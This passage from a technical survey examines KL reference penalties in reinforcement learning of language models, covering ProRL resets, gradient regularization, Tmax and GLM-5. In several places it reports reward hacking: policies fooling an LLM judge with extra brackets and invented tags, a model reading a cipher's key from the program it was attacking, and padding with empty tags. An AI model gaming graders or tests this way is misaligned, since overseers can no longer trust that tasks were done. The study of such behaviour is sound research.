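ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs on reasoning tasks, keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy so that the penalty doesn't outweigh the reward late in training. Liu and colleagues cite ProRL as evidence that a KL loss helps keep long runs stable, and note that it uses the squared form they recommend.

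In theory, resetting only weakens the penalty. If each stage reached its optimum, each would multiply the previous policy's probabilities by exp(r/β), starting from the reference model, and after i stages the policy would be optimal for β/i. In the four-summary example, four stages at β = 4 would end at the β = 1 policy, in which the glitch is common.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports better results than this predicts. On Reddit summaries with a learned reward, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β did as well. Two of the other three models also gained, but the largest Qwen model did not. On a broader set of instructions, resets were no better than an ordinary penalty for two of three model sizes.

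The researchers' explanation is that long stages let the policy settle where small changes to its weights hardly affect the reward. They argue that errors in a reward often form narrow peaks, such as a high score for one odd formatting choice, and that a policy on such a peak has a reward that is sensitive to small weight changes. They therefore also tried to avoid the peaks directly by replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the reward's gradient.

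This paper also compares learned and checkable rewards most closely. The researchers trained two Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school math problems. In one version, a program checked the answer and its format. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model saw the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. The table gives the true accuracy after training.

| | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
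|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When a program checked the output, the KL penalty lowered the small model's score by eight points and barely changed the larger model's. When a judge scored it, the penalty kept the larger model from failing almost completely. Without regularization, the policies had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented tags. The penalty's effect depended on whether the scorer could be fooled, which is broadly consistent with the claim. But the small model's gain from the penalty under the judge was within the noise, and the 1.5B figures come from single runs. The judge had also not been trained on comparisons of the reference model's responses, so the penalty probably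 helped by keeping the text ordinary enough for a general-purpose judge to score correctly. This is a looser kind of familiarity than the original argument describes.

The gradient penalty did better than the KL penalty in all four columns. It also did better with a learned reward model on the broader instructions, where the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter policy was 44.2% with no regularization, 52.8% with the KL penalty and 59.2% with the gradient penalty. It needs a second gradient computation, but generating the responses takes far longer than either computation. The theory behind it assumes that actions vary continuously and that the true reward changes smoothly, neither of which holds for mathematical answers. The gradient penalty would also not protect against a reward model whose scores are wrongly high across a broad region, such as for longer text in general.

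### What can still go wrong with a checkable reward

Programs that check a model's work can be unreliable. *Tmax* (2026) trained models to carry out tasks at a computer's command line, using 14,601 generated tasks with automatic tests. GPT-5.6 Sol judged that 76.4% of the tests were weak enough for a model to pass without finishing the task, and that another 10.9% of the tasks revealed the answer. The researchers repaired or discarded the flawed tasks. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the repaired set solved 65.6% of one benchmark, up from 59.8% with the original set. They used no reference penalty in either case, and the improvement came from correcting the reward.

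Weak tests, such as one that ignores half the task, can wrongly reward common and rare responses alike, so a reference penalty helps only if the reference model seldom cheats. The trained model still cheated in at least two benchmark tasks, once by reading a cipher's secret key from the program it was meant to attack. Neither attempt earned credit. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a simpler exploit, in which a model left its reasoning section empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model padded its answers with extra empty tags.

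Training can also collapse when the reward is sound. In the same visual reasoning study, removing the penalty easily led to collapse, and a β of only 0.0001 prevented it. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a small Gemma 4 model to write database queries, links this to a loss of variety in the model's outputs. Without a penalty, the policy's entropy collapsed early and its accuracy stopped improving. With β set to 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero after that, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy rose well past the earlier plateau. The penalty helped here by preserving exploration at the start, and the policy no longer needed it afterward.

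A reward based on a model's own confidence needs no answer key, but the model can raise it without being right. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) trained on mathematics with such a reward and found that the size of the penalty hardly affected mathematics scores but strongly affected programming performance. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), a penalty weight β of 0.005 only moderately slowed the collapse of response length.

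The programming result suggests that the penalty also protects skills that the reward does not measure. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at β = 0 the objective does not refer to the base model, so nothing in it discourages forgetting. *APO* (2025) reports this effect in a vision-language model. The model trained without the penalty was better at visual mathematics than the penalized model for most of the run, but then got worse while the penalized model kept improving slowly. The penalized model was consistently better on general benchmarks.

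Forgetting may be milder than these results suggest, because reinforcement learning stays fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty. Lambert cites a study in which forgetting closely tracked divergence from the starting model, and reinforcement learning diverged less than supervised fine-tuning to reach the same performance on a new task.

### Open models in 2026

The main open-model reports of 2026 that discuss the reference penalty describe dropping it for reasoning and agent training. *GLM-5* (2026), which covers a model trained for coding and long tasks, reports removing the KL term from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert, the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. The gradient regularization paper, however, lists a 2025 Kimi report among those that kept a KL term for stability.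 Both accounts can be right if that term measured distance from the current policy, because it would then limit updates rather than hold the model near a reference.

*Tmax* also set β to 0. Lambert, who worked on it, says that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The collapses became more common when a task took over ten turns and did not occur below five. In long tasks, the software that generates text and the software that updates the weights can compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, and some responses come from outdated versions of the policy. *Tmax* therefore ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the sampling and training policies, and GLM-5 uses a similar filter. The 500-step run that produced *Tmax*'s main model had no KL penalty and relied on this filter, larger groups of responses per prompt and more precise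 arithmetic in the model's last layer.

*GLM-5* reports that training on one objective after another weakened skills learned earlier. To recover them, training ends with a distillation stage in which the policy learns to match models saved at the end of earlier stages. For each token the policy writes, the training signal is log(π_teacher/π), where π_teacher is one of the saved models. This is the term PPO's KL penalty would add to the reward with β = 1 and the saved model as π_ref, and there is no other reward. The KL term is therefore absent while the model learns to reason and is used afterward to restore skills weakened by that training.
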